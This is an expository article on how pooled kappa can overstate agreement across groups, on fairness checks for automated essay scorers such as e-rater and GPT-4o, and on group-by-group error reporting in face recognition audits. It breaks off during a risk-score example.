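A pooled kappa is calculated from a single table of cases from all groups. By the early 1990s statisticians had noticed that such a table can overstate agreement. In an example from Banerjee and colleagues, a radiologist reading a mammogram may be more likely to call an abnormality cancer if the patient is elderly or has a family history of breast cancer, because both raise the risk. Two radiologists who do this will often agree even about scans that neither can interpret, because they lean the same way for the same patients. Banerjee and colleagues warn that ignoring such characteristics may inflate estimates of agreement.

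### Stratified kappa and tests of equal kappa

One remedy is to divide the cases into strata, such as age groups, and average the kappas from the strata. Barlow, Lai and Azen (1991), in *A comparison of methods for calculating a stratified kappa*, compared averages that weighted the strata equally, by number of cases, and by the precision of each kappa. Weighting by number of cases worked reasonably well under most of the conditions they simulated. They then applied the methods to surgeons' and graders' assessments of retinas, with patients divided by the initial severity of their disease.

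Barlow and colleagues assumed that the true kappa was the same in every stratum. If it isn't, the average may describe none of them. In 1996 Donner, Eliasziw and Klar published a test of this assumption for yes-or-no ratings. The analyst first finds P, the share of "yes" ratings in each group, averaged over the two raters. If all groups had the same kappa, k, each group's cases should divide as follows:

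- both yes: P² + P(1 − P)k
- disagreement: 2P(1 − P)(1 − k)
- both no: (1 − P)² + P(1 − P)k

A chi-square statistic then measures how far the actual counts are from the expected ones. Each group keeps its own P, so the test allows for differences between groups in how common the labels are. It assumes that both raters say "yes" equally often within a group, and it fails if they give everyone in a group the same label. Donner and Klar adapted the approach to related hypotheses in the same year.

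Similar tests now exist for Gwet's AC1. Honda and Ohyama (2020) derived one in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, and *Homogeneity Test of the First-Order Agreement Coefficient in a Stratified Design* later addressed the same problem. In Honda and Ohyama's simulations, with 20 cases in each of two groups and "yes" and "no" equally common, their test detected a gap between true values of 0.1 and 0.5 in only 24% of trials, so a finding of no difference should be read cautiously. In some settings, the chi-square method reported a difference in 17% of trials where none existed, when the intended rate was 5%.

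Researchers nevertheless take such a result as grounds for using a single figure. Albayrak, in *Package 'kaphom'*, which describes software for these tests, advises that one summary kappa is acceptable if the test does not reject equality. Others compare the kappas by eye. *Concordance between medical records and interview data in correctional facilities* compared kappas with and without dividing the sample by gender, found them similar, and calculated sensitivity and specificity only for men and women together.

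When kappas do differ, the pooled figure can hide a serious problem. The two examiners who checked dogs' eyes in the previous section had a kappa of 0.18 for left eyes and 0.91 for right eyes. Pooling all 118 eyes in one table would give a kappa of about 0.60. Banerjee and colleagues point out that two eyes of one patient tend to be alike, so analysts who treat them as separate cases get confidence intervals that are too narrow.

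Combining the cases can also be misleading when the groups have equal kappas. Two groups that each have a kappa of 0 can have a pooled kappa of 0.80.

### The pooling identity

Suppose a model labels people from several groups, and the analyst has reference labels for everyone. Three quantities describe each group:

- w is the group's share of all cases.
- k is its within-group kappa.
- D is 1 minus its within-group chance agreement.

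Pooled observed agreement is the average of the groups' observed agreement, weighted by w. Chance agreement does not average this way, because it is a sum of products. Each product is how often a label is the correct one multiplied by how often the model predicts it. The average of these products over the groups differs from the product of the averages by a covariance, which is positive if the model predicts a label more often in the groups where that label is more common.

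Let C be the sum of these covariances over all labels. Then:

pooled chance agreement = average within-group chance agreement − C

Combining the groups therefore changes chance agreement by C and leaves observed agreement as it was. Within each group, observed agreement exceeds chance agreement by D × k. Putting both facts into the formula for kappa gives:

pooled kappa = (sum of wDk + C) / (sum of wD + C)

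If C is 0, pooled kappa is an average of the group kappas, weighted by wD. If C is positive, it has the same effect as adding a group with a kappa of 1 and a weight of C, so pooled kappa is a weighted average of the group kappas and 1.

A model can reach a high pooled kappa in two ways. It can do well in the large groups, since a small group has a small w and hardly affects the average. It can also learn which labels are common in which groups. This raises C even if the model can't distinguish between members of the same group.

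With two groups and two labels, C is easy to calculate:

C = 2 × w of one group × w of the other × difference in true "yes" rates × difference in predicted "yes" rates

The anaemia study by Macciò and colleagues gives a real example of the second route. Kappa between its treatment rules and the oncologists was 0.64 overall. The published figures imply a weighted average of about 0.41 for the three subgroups, which differed in iron status, and a C of about 0.24. Much of the pooled agreement therefore came from the rules and the oncologists both matching treatment to iron status. Iron status should influence treatment, so this is not a fault in the rules. But for a doctor who already knows a patient's iron status, 0.41 is a better guide than 0.64 to how far the rules and the oncologists agree on the remaining decision.

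C is negative if a model predicts a label less often in the group where that label is more common. Suppose that 70% of one group of 500 are truly "yes" and the model predicts "yes" for 30%, all of them correctly. In another group of 500, 30% are truly "yes" and the model predicts "yes" for 70%, including all the true cases. Kappa is 0.31 in each group but 0.20 when the groups are pooled.

The identity also holds for quadratic weighted kappa, the version for ordered scores. D is then the group's chance penalty, and C is twice the covariance between the groups' average true scores and average predicted scores. For example, a machine might mark equal numbers of essays from two school years, where the teachers' marks average 2 in one year and 4 in the other. The machine gets both averages right, but within each year its marks are unrelated to the teachers'. If the teachers' marks and the machine's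 marks each have a variance of 0.5 within each year, D is 1 for each year and C is 2. Pooled quadratic weighted kappa is therefore 2/3, or about 0.67, although it is 0 within each year.

Analysts can leave C out by averaging observed and chance agreement over the groups before they calculate kappa. Banerjee and colleagues describe how Schouten did this for left and right eyes in 1993. Moons and Vandervieren discuss averaging over categories in the same way, for raters who may assign several categories to one case. Researchers who work on such ratings call the result a "pooled kappa", which is confusing because it excludes C, the term that appears when groups share one table.

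### Three populations with one pooled table

The next table describes three invented populations of 1,000 people. In each, a model predicts whether people would answer "yes" or "no" to a survey question.

| Population and group | Yes, predicted yes | Yes, predicted no | No, predicted yes | No, predicted no | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even errors: majority of 900 | 405 | 45 | 45 | 405 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
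| Even errors: minority of 100 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Concentrated errors: majority of 900 | 425 | 25 | 25 | 425 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Concentrated errors: minority of 100 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Opposed groups: 500 who mostly say yes | 450 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Opposed groups: 500 who mostly say no | 0 | 50 | 0 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Each population as a whole | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

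The pooled kappa of 0.80 describes both groups fairly when their error rates are equal. But if half of the model's 100 errors fall on the minority, who are a tenth of the people, its predictions for them are no better than coin tosses. Pooled kappa is still 0.80 because the minority has little weight in it.

In the population with opposed groups, 90% of one group and 10% of the other would answer "yes". The model uses only a person's group, so it predicts "yes" for everyone in the first group and "no" for everyone in the second. It is wrong about all 100 people who disagree with most of their group. The wD terms add up to 0.10 and C is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.40, so pooled kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80, all of which comes from C.

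An analyst would find this model's problem by calculating kappa within each group, or by checking how many dissenters the model identified in each. Reporting accuracy separately for each group would not reveal it, because accuracy is 0.90 in both, as in the population with even errors.

Selecting by pooled kappa can even favour models that remove dissenters. Suppose another model assigns "yes" at random to 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. It predicts the right number of dissenters in each group, but usually picks the wrong people. Its expected accuracy is 0.82 and its pooled kappa 0.64, so it would rank below the model that predicted no dissent.

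A model that predicts opinions only from group membership has a lower pooled kappa when the groups' opinions differ less. If two equally large groups lean in opposite directions to the same degree, the model's pooled kappa is 2 × majority share − 1, where the majority share is the proportion of each group that holds its usual opinion. Kappa is therefore 0.40 when the share is 70% and 0.62 when it is 81%. A kappa of 0.62 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

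No other metric calculated from the pooled table can separate the three populations. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022), a comparison of many coefficients like kappa, gives a formula for kappa that uses only the four counts in a two-by-two table:

kappa = 2(ad − bc) / ((a + c)(c + d) + (b + d)(a + b))

Here a and d are the numbers of cases on which the two sets of labels agree, and b and c are the numbers on which they disagree. The Matthews correlation coefficient and the F1 score also depend only on these four counts, so they are the same in all three populations, at 0.80 and 0.90 respectively. The same is true of AC1, overall sensitivity and any other coefficient calculated from these counts alone.

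The analyst needs to know each person's group. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because making every count 100 times larger would only shrink the confidence interval around 0.80 in all three populations.

### Clear and unclear cases

The groups in a pooled table can also be types of case, such as clear and unclear ones. Guggenmoos-Holzmann (1996), in *The Meaning of Kappa*, imagined a rater who labels the same cases more than once. The rater always gives a clear case the same label but guesses when a case is unclear. In the identity, kappa is then 1 for the clear cases and 0 for the unclear ones.

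The overall kappa equals the share of clear cases if the rater calls the same proportion of clear and unclear cases positive, but it can differ from that share otherwise. In one of Guggenmoos-Holzmann's examples, 70% of cases are clear and two sevenths of those are positive. If the rater calls one in six of the unclear cases positive, kappa is 0.78. If the rater calls half of the unclear cases positive, kappa is 0.67.

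Guggenmoos-Holzmann also analysed 70 prostate biopsies that one pathologist had examined for cancer three times. Kappa was 0.79, but the share of clear specimens was 0.65 when estimated with a model that allowed a separate guessing rate for unclear specimens. According to this model, the pathologist found cancer in 64% of the clear specimens and, when guessing, in 18% of the unclear ones. With these figures, the pooling identity also gives a kappa of 0.79.

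The estimate of 0.65 is rough, with a standard error of 0.20, but a model with equal rates for clear and unclear specimens fitted the data significantly worse. Two readings per specimen would not have revealed this, because a two-by-two table contains too little information to estimate the guessing rate separately.

A rater's guesses may also depend on what the rater knows about the patient. Guggenmoos-Holzmann discusses a study of exercise tests for coronary artery disease, in which sensitivity was higher and specificity lower for men and older people, who have more of the disease. Doctors who knew a patient's age and sex may have been quicker to interpret an unclear result as positive in these groups. The differences may also be due to how patients were selected to have the diagnosis confirmed. Research on patients with typical chest pain fits the first explanation, since the test had higher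 sensitivity and lower specificity for them only when the readers were not blinded.

A reader who does this resembles the model that judged people by their group. The reader's guesses improve the pooled figures to the extent that they follow real differences in prevalence, but they don't help distinguish two patients of the same age and sex.

### Simpson's paradox

Simpson's paradox occurs when a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within every subgroup. Lerman (2017), in *Computational Social Scientist Beware*, gives examples from online behaviour and argues that data from mixed populations are especially prone to it. Such a reversal can also occur when an analyst compares two models by their pooled kappa.

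In the earlier example, two groups of 500 have opposite majority opinions, each held by 90% of the group. A rival model is designed to identify individual dissenters. In each group, it finds 40 of the 50 dissenters but also labels 80 people as dissenters when they hold their group's majority opinion.

| Model | Kappa in each group | Pooled kappa | Accuracy in each group and overall |
|---|---|---|---|
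| Uses group alone | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Looks for dissenters | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

The rival has the higher kappa in both groups but the lower pooled kappa. Accuracy cannot reverse in this way if both models label the same people, because pooled accuracy weights the groups by their shares, which are the same for both models. Kappa can reverse because C depends on the predictions. The rival makes 180 errors instead of 100, so it isn't better for every purpose, but anyone who wanted to find dissenters would prefer it.

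Yarnold (2015), in *Estimating Inter-Rater Reliability Using Pooled Data Induces Paradoxical Confounding*, compared the reliability of pooled ratings with that of separate pairs of raters. The ratings used the Emergency Severity Index, a scale of how urgently emergency patients need care. Yarnold found that pooling had distorted the results. He suspected that this happens with all rating instruments, and that pooled estimates are probably too high.

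The identity partly supports this suspicion. If some pairs of nurses see mostly serious cases and others mostly minor ones, both nurses in a pair will tend to use the same labels often. C will then be positive, and pooled kappa will be higher than the average for the pairs. Raters with any skill should usually produce this pattern. But pooled kappa is not always an overestimate, because C can be negative, as it was for the model that predicted "yes" least often where "yes" was most common.

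Sometimes the combined table is the right one to use, rather than the separate tables. *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives conditions under which the paradox cannot occur, and describes cases where those conditions fail but the combined table still gives the correct answer. In an agricultural example that Lindley and Novick published in 1981, one variety of plant has the better yield overall, but the other does better among both tall plants and short ones. A farmer should choose the variety with the better overall yield, because the variety affects how tall the plants grow. Comparing only plants of equal height would remove part of that variety's advantage.

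A similar judgement applies to C. The anaemia rules are meant partly to sort patients by iron status, so it is reasonable to count their success at it. A model of survey answers that is given each person's religion as an input does not have to work out who belongs to which religion. Its users may still want to know how opinions differ between religions, but they should leave C out if they want to know who holds which opinion within one.

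### When pooled kappa is informative

Pooled kappa indicates how well labels distinguish members of a whole population whose groups occur in the same proportions as in the sample. It can suit a programme that has to sort everyone and for which an error is equally serious whoever it affects. If the proportions change, pooled kappa may change too, even if nothing changes within any group.

Pooled kappa also describes the separate groups if their kappas are similar and C is close to 0. Analysts who know the groups can check both conditions by listing the within-group kappas and comparing their weighted average with the pooled value, since any gap between the two comes from C. Testing only whether the group kappas are equal would not reveal the problem in the population with opposed groups, where both group kappas are 0.

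A low pooled kappa is usually more informative about the groups than a high one. As long as C is not negative, pooled kappa can't be lower than the weighted average of the group kappas, so a pooled kappa of 0.30 means that at least one group has a kappa of 0.30 or less. A pooled kappa of 0.80 doesn't set a minimum for any group's kappa.

Even when the groups are unknown, the total number of errors limits how high the error rate in a large group can be. With 100 errors among 1,000 people, the rate can't exceed 20% in a group of 500 or 50% in a group of 200, but it could reach 100% in a group of 100. If the model made only ten errors, the rate in a group of 100 couldn't exceed 10%.

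This limit applies to error rates, not to within-group kappa. If two groups of 500 were split 99 to 1 in opposite directions, a model that predicted from group membership alone would make ten errors. Its pooled kappa would be 0.98, but it would misclassify everyone who disagreed with their group's majority.

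## Automated essay scoring and its group checks, 1999 to 2026

An essay-scoring program can agree closely with human raters overall and still score one group's essays too high or too low. Researchers at ETS, the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL exams, had evidence of this by the late 1990s. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, a collection of ETS studies, cite a 1999 comparison in which ETS's scoring program, e-rater, gave Chinese speakers higher scores than human raters did, and Arabic and Spanish speakers lower ones.

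### Weighted kappa as a pass mark

Quadratic weighted kappa suited essay scoring because two people already graded each essay in large exams, using a short ordered scale such as 1 to 6. Graders often differ by one point, and quadratic weights penalise that only lightly. A testing organisation that wanted to replace one of the two people with a machine could compare the kappa between the machine and a person with the kappa between the two people. In 2012 a competition on the data science website Kaggle ranked essay-scoring programs by quadratic weighted kappa, which helped make the measure standard in machine learning.

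High agreement on ordinary essays is a poor guide to how a machine will score people who write differently. The version of e-rater that ETS adopted for the GRE in 2008 measures features such as grammar, organisation and vocabulary, and adds them up with weights fitted to human scores. Wendler and Bridgeman include an earlier experiment in which 27 people who knew how e-rater worked wrote 63 essays to trick it. Two human raters' scores on these essays correlated at 0.82, but e-rater's scores correlated with theirs at only 0.42 and 0.37. Repeating paragraphs several times was one of the best ways to get an undeserved high score.

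Testing also has its own definition of fairness, which made group checks a natural addition. Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019) explain in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* that a test is fair if differences in scores come only from differences in the skills it is supposed to measure. A scoring system that gives one nationality extra points for a stylistic habit fails this standard, no matter how high its kappa is.

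Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, proposed criteria that became the usual reference for test makers. Later ETS publications, including a chapter that Williamson co-wrote, give the main thresholds as follows:

- The machine's weighted kappa and correlation with human scores should be at least 0.70.
- Neither figure should be more than 0.10 below the figure for two human raters.
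- The standardised mean difference between machine and human scores should be no more than 0.15 in either direction.
- For each subgroup, the limit on that difference is 0.10.

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, explain that 0.70 was chosen because at that level the scoring model accounts for roughly half the variance in scores and error accounts for the rest. This reasoning fits a correlation better than it fits kappa, because the square of a 0.70 correlation is 0.49.

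### The standardised mean difference

The standardised mean difference expresses the gap between average machine and human scores in standard deviations:

standardised mean difference = (mean machine score − mean human score) / standard deviation of human scores

Some analysts divide by the pooled standard deviation of both sets of scores instead. A positive value means the machine gives higher scores on average than the raters do.

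Suppose human scores have a standard deviation of 1. A machine copies them exactly, except that it takes one point from everyone in a group that makes up a tenth of the test takers. The raters' scores for this group have the same average and spread as their scores for everyone else. The mean squared error is then 0.1. The deductions raise the variance of the machine's scores to 1.09 and lower their mean by 0.1, so:

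quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − 0.1 / (1 + 1.09 + 0.1²) = 0.95

The standardised mean difference is −1 for the group, ten times the subgroup limit, but −0.1 for all test takers together, which is acceptable. The machine therefore meets every overall criterion and fails only the subgroup check. Even if it lowered each group member's score by 1.5 points, kappa would be 0.90 and the overall difference would be exactly at the limit of 0.15.

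Weighted kappa within the group would be a weaker warning, because at 0.67 it is only just below the pass mark. The machine in the first section that marked every essay one point too high had the same kappa. An analyst still needs both figures for each group, because the mean difference can miss errors that kappa detects. If a machine gave a group's members random scores with the right average, their standardised mean difference would be 0, which indicates no problem, but their kappa would also be 0, which indicates no agreement beyond chance.

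### Differences by country, ethnicity and gender on the GRE

Before ETS used e-rater on the GRE, its researchers tested the program on more than 750,000 essays from 2006 and 2007. Some of the essays gave an opinion on an issue, and others assessed an argument. For issue essays, e-rater's correlation with a human rater was on average 0.06 higher than the correlation between two human raters. Overall, the standardised mean difference between e-rater's scores and the human raters' scores was 0.01 for issue essays and 0.02 for argument essays. But e-rater's issue scores for test takers in China were up to 0.60 standard deviations higher than the human raters' scores, and its argument scores for African American test takers were up to 0.18 standard deviations lower.

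Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali examined these differences more closely in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (2014), a summary of their 2012 article. On issue essays, e-rater correlated more highly with a human rater than two human raters did with each other, for both genders and every US ethnic group. Average human and e-rater scores were similar for most of these groups, although human raters gave African American and American Indian men slightly higher scores than e-rater did. On argument essays, African American test takers received an average of about 3.3 from human raters and 3.1 from e-rater.

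The largest gap was again for mainland China, where issue essays averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human raters. Bridgeman and colleagues found only small gaps elsewhere in Asia, including Taiwan, which shares a language with mainland China, so they doubted that language was the cause. They suggested that coaching schools in mainland China had taught students to memorise long passages of correct but generic prose, which human raters mark down when it is off topic. The gap was smaller on argument essays, where such passages are harder to fit in.

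A later ETS study sampled 1,000 essays for each of 101 issue questions from 2009 and 2010. As Wendler and Bridgeman report, e-rater met all the overall criteria. These are some of the results by group:

| Group | Essays | Human average | e-rater average | Standardised mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | 0.68 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | 0.09 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
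| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |

About 4% of the essays came from mainland China, so the gap of 0.45 points for that group raised e-rater's overall average by only about 0.02 points, too little for the overall mean difference to reveal the gap.

These gaps did not feed directly into test takers' results, because ETS had already decided to use e-rater only to check human scores after seeing the group differences in the 2006 and 2007 essays. If the program's score is within half a point of the rater's, the rater's score stands. Otherwise a second person grades the essay, and the test taker gets the average of the two human scores. In the researchers' simulation, this rule left no worrying subgroup differences, but 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays needed more than one human score. The rule limits the harm from e-rater's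 own biases, but it can't catch a bias that e-rater shares with the raters, because their scores would then agree.

### Three definitions of fairness

A large mean difference doesn't always mean that a machine responds to something distinctive about a group. Loukina and colleagues, all at ETS, showed this with spoken answers from an English test. They selected 4,452 test takers, 742 for each of six native languages, whose 26,710 answers human raters had scored from 1 to 4. Three quarters of the answers served to train scoring models and the rest to test them. They compared three definitions of fairness:

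- Overall score accuracy requires the machine's squared errors to be equally large for every group.
- Overall score difference requires the machine to be no more generous or severe towards one group than another, compared with human scores.
- Conditional score difference requires the same among people with the same human score.

For each definition, they calculated the percentage of variation in the machine's errors explained by native language. A higher percentage means less fairness. The first two models in the table are simulations. One adds random noise to the human scores without using any information about language, and the other uses only a person's native country and the country where they took the test. The other three are versions of a real speech-scoring engine.

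| Model | Correlation with human scores | Overall accuracy | Overall difference | Conditional difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score plus noise | 0.83 | 0.3% | 5.8% | Not significant |
| Countries only | 0.44 | 1.1% | 0.2% | 20.7% |
| Engine with all 77 features | 0.71 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| Separate engine for each language | 0.72 | 0.3% | Not significant | 13.5% |
| Engine with 34 features | 0.67 | 0.4% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

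The noisy model exceeded the subgroup limit for two languages, with standardised mean differences of −0.13 for German speakers and 0.11 for Japanese speakers. The model took no account of language, but noise pulls predictions towards the overall average. This lowers scores for a group that does well, as German speakers did (average 3.35), and raises them for a group that does badly, as Japanese speakers did (2.29). The differences shrank to below 0.02 when Loukina and colleagues compared samples with the same distribution of human scores in each group. The remedy was therefore to make the model more accurate, rather than to look for a fault in how it handled German accents.

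By contrast, the model that used only countries had almost no overall difference, because it gave each group roughly the right average, but it failed the conditional test badly because it ignored what people had said. It resembles the survey model in the previous section that predicted people's answers from their group alone.

Fixing the real engine involved a similar trade-off. The researchers built the 34-feature version by removing every feature for which native language explained more than 3% of the variation among people with the same human score. This halved the conditional difference but more than doubled the overall one. Training a separate engine for each language had the opposite effect. Loukina and colleagues conclude that a machine can satisfy all three definitions only if it matches human scores perfectly or if the groups' human scores have the same distribution. They consider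 failing the conditional definition unacceptable for a high-stakes international exam.

The result can also depend on how an analyst standardises the scores. Loukina and colleagues first standardised the human and machine scores separately, using each set's own mean and standard deviation. If a machine's scores are half as spread out as the raters' and a group averages one human standard deviation above the mean on both, this method gives a difference of +1, while the simpler formula gives 0. This helps explain why the countries-only model had a standardised mean difference of 0.93 for German speakers, although its average score for them was about right.

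### Language models as essay scorers

Programs like e-rater need experts to design their features. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) find large language models appealing for high-stakes tests because they need much less of this work. However, without designed features it is harder to trace a difference between groups to its cause.

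Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS tested GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 13,121 argumentative essays by US students in grades 8 to 12. The model received the human raters' scoring guide but no graded examples (zero-shot scoring). Neither the model nor the raters were given the students' race. The Hechinger Report, an education news organisation, published results from a June 2024 draft of the study.

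The raters gave the essays an average score of 3.7 on a scale of 1 to 6, and GPT-4o gave them 2.8. Asian American students averaged 4.3 from the raters and 3.2 from GPT-4o, a gap of 1.1 points, compared with about 0.9 for white, Black and Hispanic students. Adding 0.9 points to every GPT-4o score would correct the overall average but still leave Asian American students about 0.2 points below the raters' average for them.

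Johnson and Zhang did not know the reason. One possible reason is that GPT-4o rarely gave top marks. It awarded three sixes, while the raters awarded 732. The raters gave Asian American students the highest average scores, and a model that rarely gives top marks lowers the strongest group's scores most, much as the noisy model did with German speakers. Comparing students with the same human score would help to show whether anything else was involved.

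The direction of such differences has varied between programs. The Hechinger Report mentions a scorer from a 2021 competition, built on the older language model BERT, that gave Asian Americans higher marks on a reading test than human raters did. A group check on one program therefore can't replace a check on the program that succeeds it.

High agreement sometimes accompanies small group differences, and *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) describes this as the general tendency, citing a 2023 challenge to score answers from a national maths assessment. In an earlier challenge, however, the three best entries had weighted kappas within 0.05 of the human raters' and still showed some bias, mostly for English learners and students with disabilities. The tendency is plausible, because a machine that makes few errors overall can make only a few in any one group.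 But the worked example showed that kappa can stay at 0.95 while a tenth of test takers each lose a full point.

By 2024, developers of language-model scorers often reported kappa and group differences together. In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) trained the language model XLNet to score persuasive essays. It did well on weighted kappa, and they then analysed scoring differences by gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) applied Loukina and colleagues' three definitions alongside weighted kappa. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* lists weighted kappa among its metrics for the state's school tests.

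*Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) follows the 2012 criteria and treats the standardised mean difference as a measure of bias, provided the group is well represented in the data. The condition matters because small groups give imprecise estimates. If human and machine scores have equal means, standard deviations of 1 and a weighted kappa of 0.80, the mean difference for a group of 100 has a margin of error of about 0.12, which is larger than the subgroup limit of 0.10.

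In *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts* (August 2026), Badola, Zhang and Li tested whether essays written by a language model could make up for a shortage of real ones. They added these essays to the training data for under-represented groups and measured the change in weighted kappa and the standardised mean difference. They also asked language models to guess the race of each essay's supposed writer, and separated the essays the models guessed correctly from those they got wrong. The models guessed poorly, but the researchers found that the added essays could still reduce bias. This suggests that the essays may help even if they don't capture anything distinctive about how a group writes.

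Language models may also respond to a writer's background without being told about it. *Does the Prompt-Based Large Language Model Recognize Students’ Demographics and Introduce Bias* investigates this with more than 25,000 student essays. GPT-4o guessed each writer's gender and whether English was their first language, and the study examined how these guesses related to bias in the model's scores.

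### Bias in the human scores

All these checks treat human scores as correct, although ETS itself lists stereotyping of groups among the errors human raters make. Suppose every rater scores one group's essays half a standard deviation too low. A machine that copied the raters would have a weighted kappa of 1 and a mean difference of 0 for the group, while a machine that scored the group correctly would have a difference of +0.5 and fail the check. Agreement with human scores therefore cannot prove whether a machine is fair or biased.

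Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, have a good answer to part of this objection. They separate random error, such as one rater's bad day, from bias that raters share. To deal with random error, they define an essay's true score as the average it would get from a very large number of raters. The machine can then be judged by how well it predicts that average:

proportional reduction in mean squared error = 1 − mean squared error against true scores / variance of true scores

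A value of 1 means perfect prediction. An analyst doesn't need to observe true scores, but needs two human scores for some answers to estimate how much raters vary. Casabianca and colleagues (2023) describe a writing question on which two raters' scores correlated at 0.82, while the machine's value on the prediction measure was 0.99. A machine can agree with a rater better than a second rater does because its scores don't add another person's random error.

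Random error also complicates the conditional test of fairness. In Loukina and colleagues' study, two raters' scores for the same answer correlated at only 0.66. Suppose that true scores account for 60% of the variance in human scores within each language group. A German speaker with a human score of 3 would then have an expected true score of 3.14, because the German average was 3.35. For a Japanese speaker with the same human score, it would be 2.72. A machine that measured true scores perfectly would therefore favour the German speaker by 0.42 points and fail the conditional test. With all 77 features, the real engine favoured German speakers by about 0.49 points, so some of this gap may come from noisy human scores.

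The true score does not correct a bias that all raters share, because if they all score a group too low, their average is also too low. Psychometricians usually respond by looking for evidence beyond the essay scores. ETS's guidelines call for comparing essay scores with other parts of the exam and with university grades, including separately for each subgroup. If a group later earned higher grades than its essay scores predicted, the raters might have scored it too low. But grades depend on much besides writing, and the people who award them may share the raters' biases.

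Experts can also rescore disputed essays. For the GRE, five experts reviewed 403 essays on which e-rater and the human raters had differed most, written by African American test takers and by test takers from mainland China and Taiwan. They found that e-rater was too lenient on language errors and gave too much credit for length. This supports the raters' lower scores for test takers from mainland China, although the experts were human raters too. A fuller report on this work, *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018), also found that the structure of the scoring scale strongly influenced human scores.

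A gap between the scores that human raters give different groups is also not enough to prove that the raters are biased. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* reports that Asian and Pacific Islander students scored slightly higher than Black students, even though the raters had received anti-bias training. It notes that unequal schooling could also contribute to the difference. If it does, a machine that gave both groups the same average score would hide a real inequality in what the students had learned.

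## Reporting errors group by group, 2018 to 2026

ETS had compared its scoring program's results between groups since the 1990s, but many developers of other machine learning systems still published only an overall figure. In 2014, Facebook researchers reported that their face recognition system was 97.35% accurate on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of celebrity photographs. They gave no breakdown by race or gender, although an estimated 77.5% of the people in the collection were male and 83.5% were white. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) questioned whether such a figure applied to women or people who were not white. Its audit of commercial software led other researchers to ask the same question about models in medicine and other fields.

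### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face in a photograph as male or female. Women with darker skin made up only 4.4% and 7.4% of the people in two existing test collections, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru split into lighter and darker halves.

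| Program | Overall accuracy | Error, darker women | Error, darker men | Error, lighter women | Error, lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker women made up 21.3% of the parliamentarians but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. A breakdown by gender alone or skin type alone would have understated the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker faces, about half its rate for darker women.

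The paper calls its accuracy figures "positive predictive value", which normally means the share of positive predictions that are correct. However, the published numbers are consistent with each other only if they are the share of each group's members whom the program labelled correctly. On that reading, Microsoft's program has an overall kappa of about 0.87, which Landis and Koch would call "almost perfect", but kappa is about 0.99 for lighter faces and 0.74 for darker ones.

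Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately to check whether the gap arose because the European portraits were sharper and better posed than the African ones. South Africa's portraits were consistent, and its parliament included both lighter and darker members. Microsoft's program mislabelled 23.8% of the darker women there and nobody else, so differences in photo quality can't fully explain the gap. Skin colour may not be the direct cause either. They suggest that the training data may also have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting gender.

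*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports that all three companies updated their programs within seven months, and that their error rates for darker women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's error rate was 8.66% overall but 31.37% for darker women, and Kairos's was 6.60% overall but 22.50% for darker women. The contrast suggests that public criticism pushed the named companies to improve, but that their competitors did not learn much from it.

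Researchers can report errors only for groups that appear in the test data. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used a model to sort the faces in several popular datasets on a ten-tone scale. None of the datasets, including those designed for fairness tests, had a significant share of faces in the five darkest tones.

### Error rates, gaps and ratios

A model can be equally accurate in two groups even if it makes opposite mistakes in them. Suppose 400 patients belong to a majority group and 100 to a minority group. A model gives each patient a risk score of 0.8 or 0.2 and predicts illness for everyone who scores 0.8.

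| Group and score | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 0.8 | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Majority, 0.2 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Minority, 0.8 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Minority, 0.2 | 15 | 60 | 75 |

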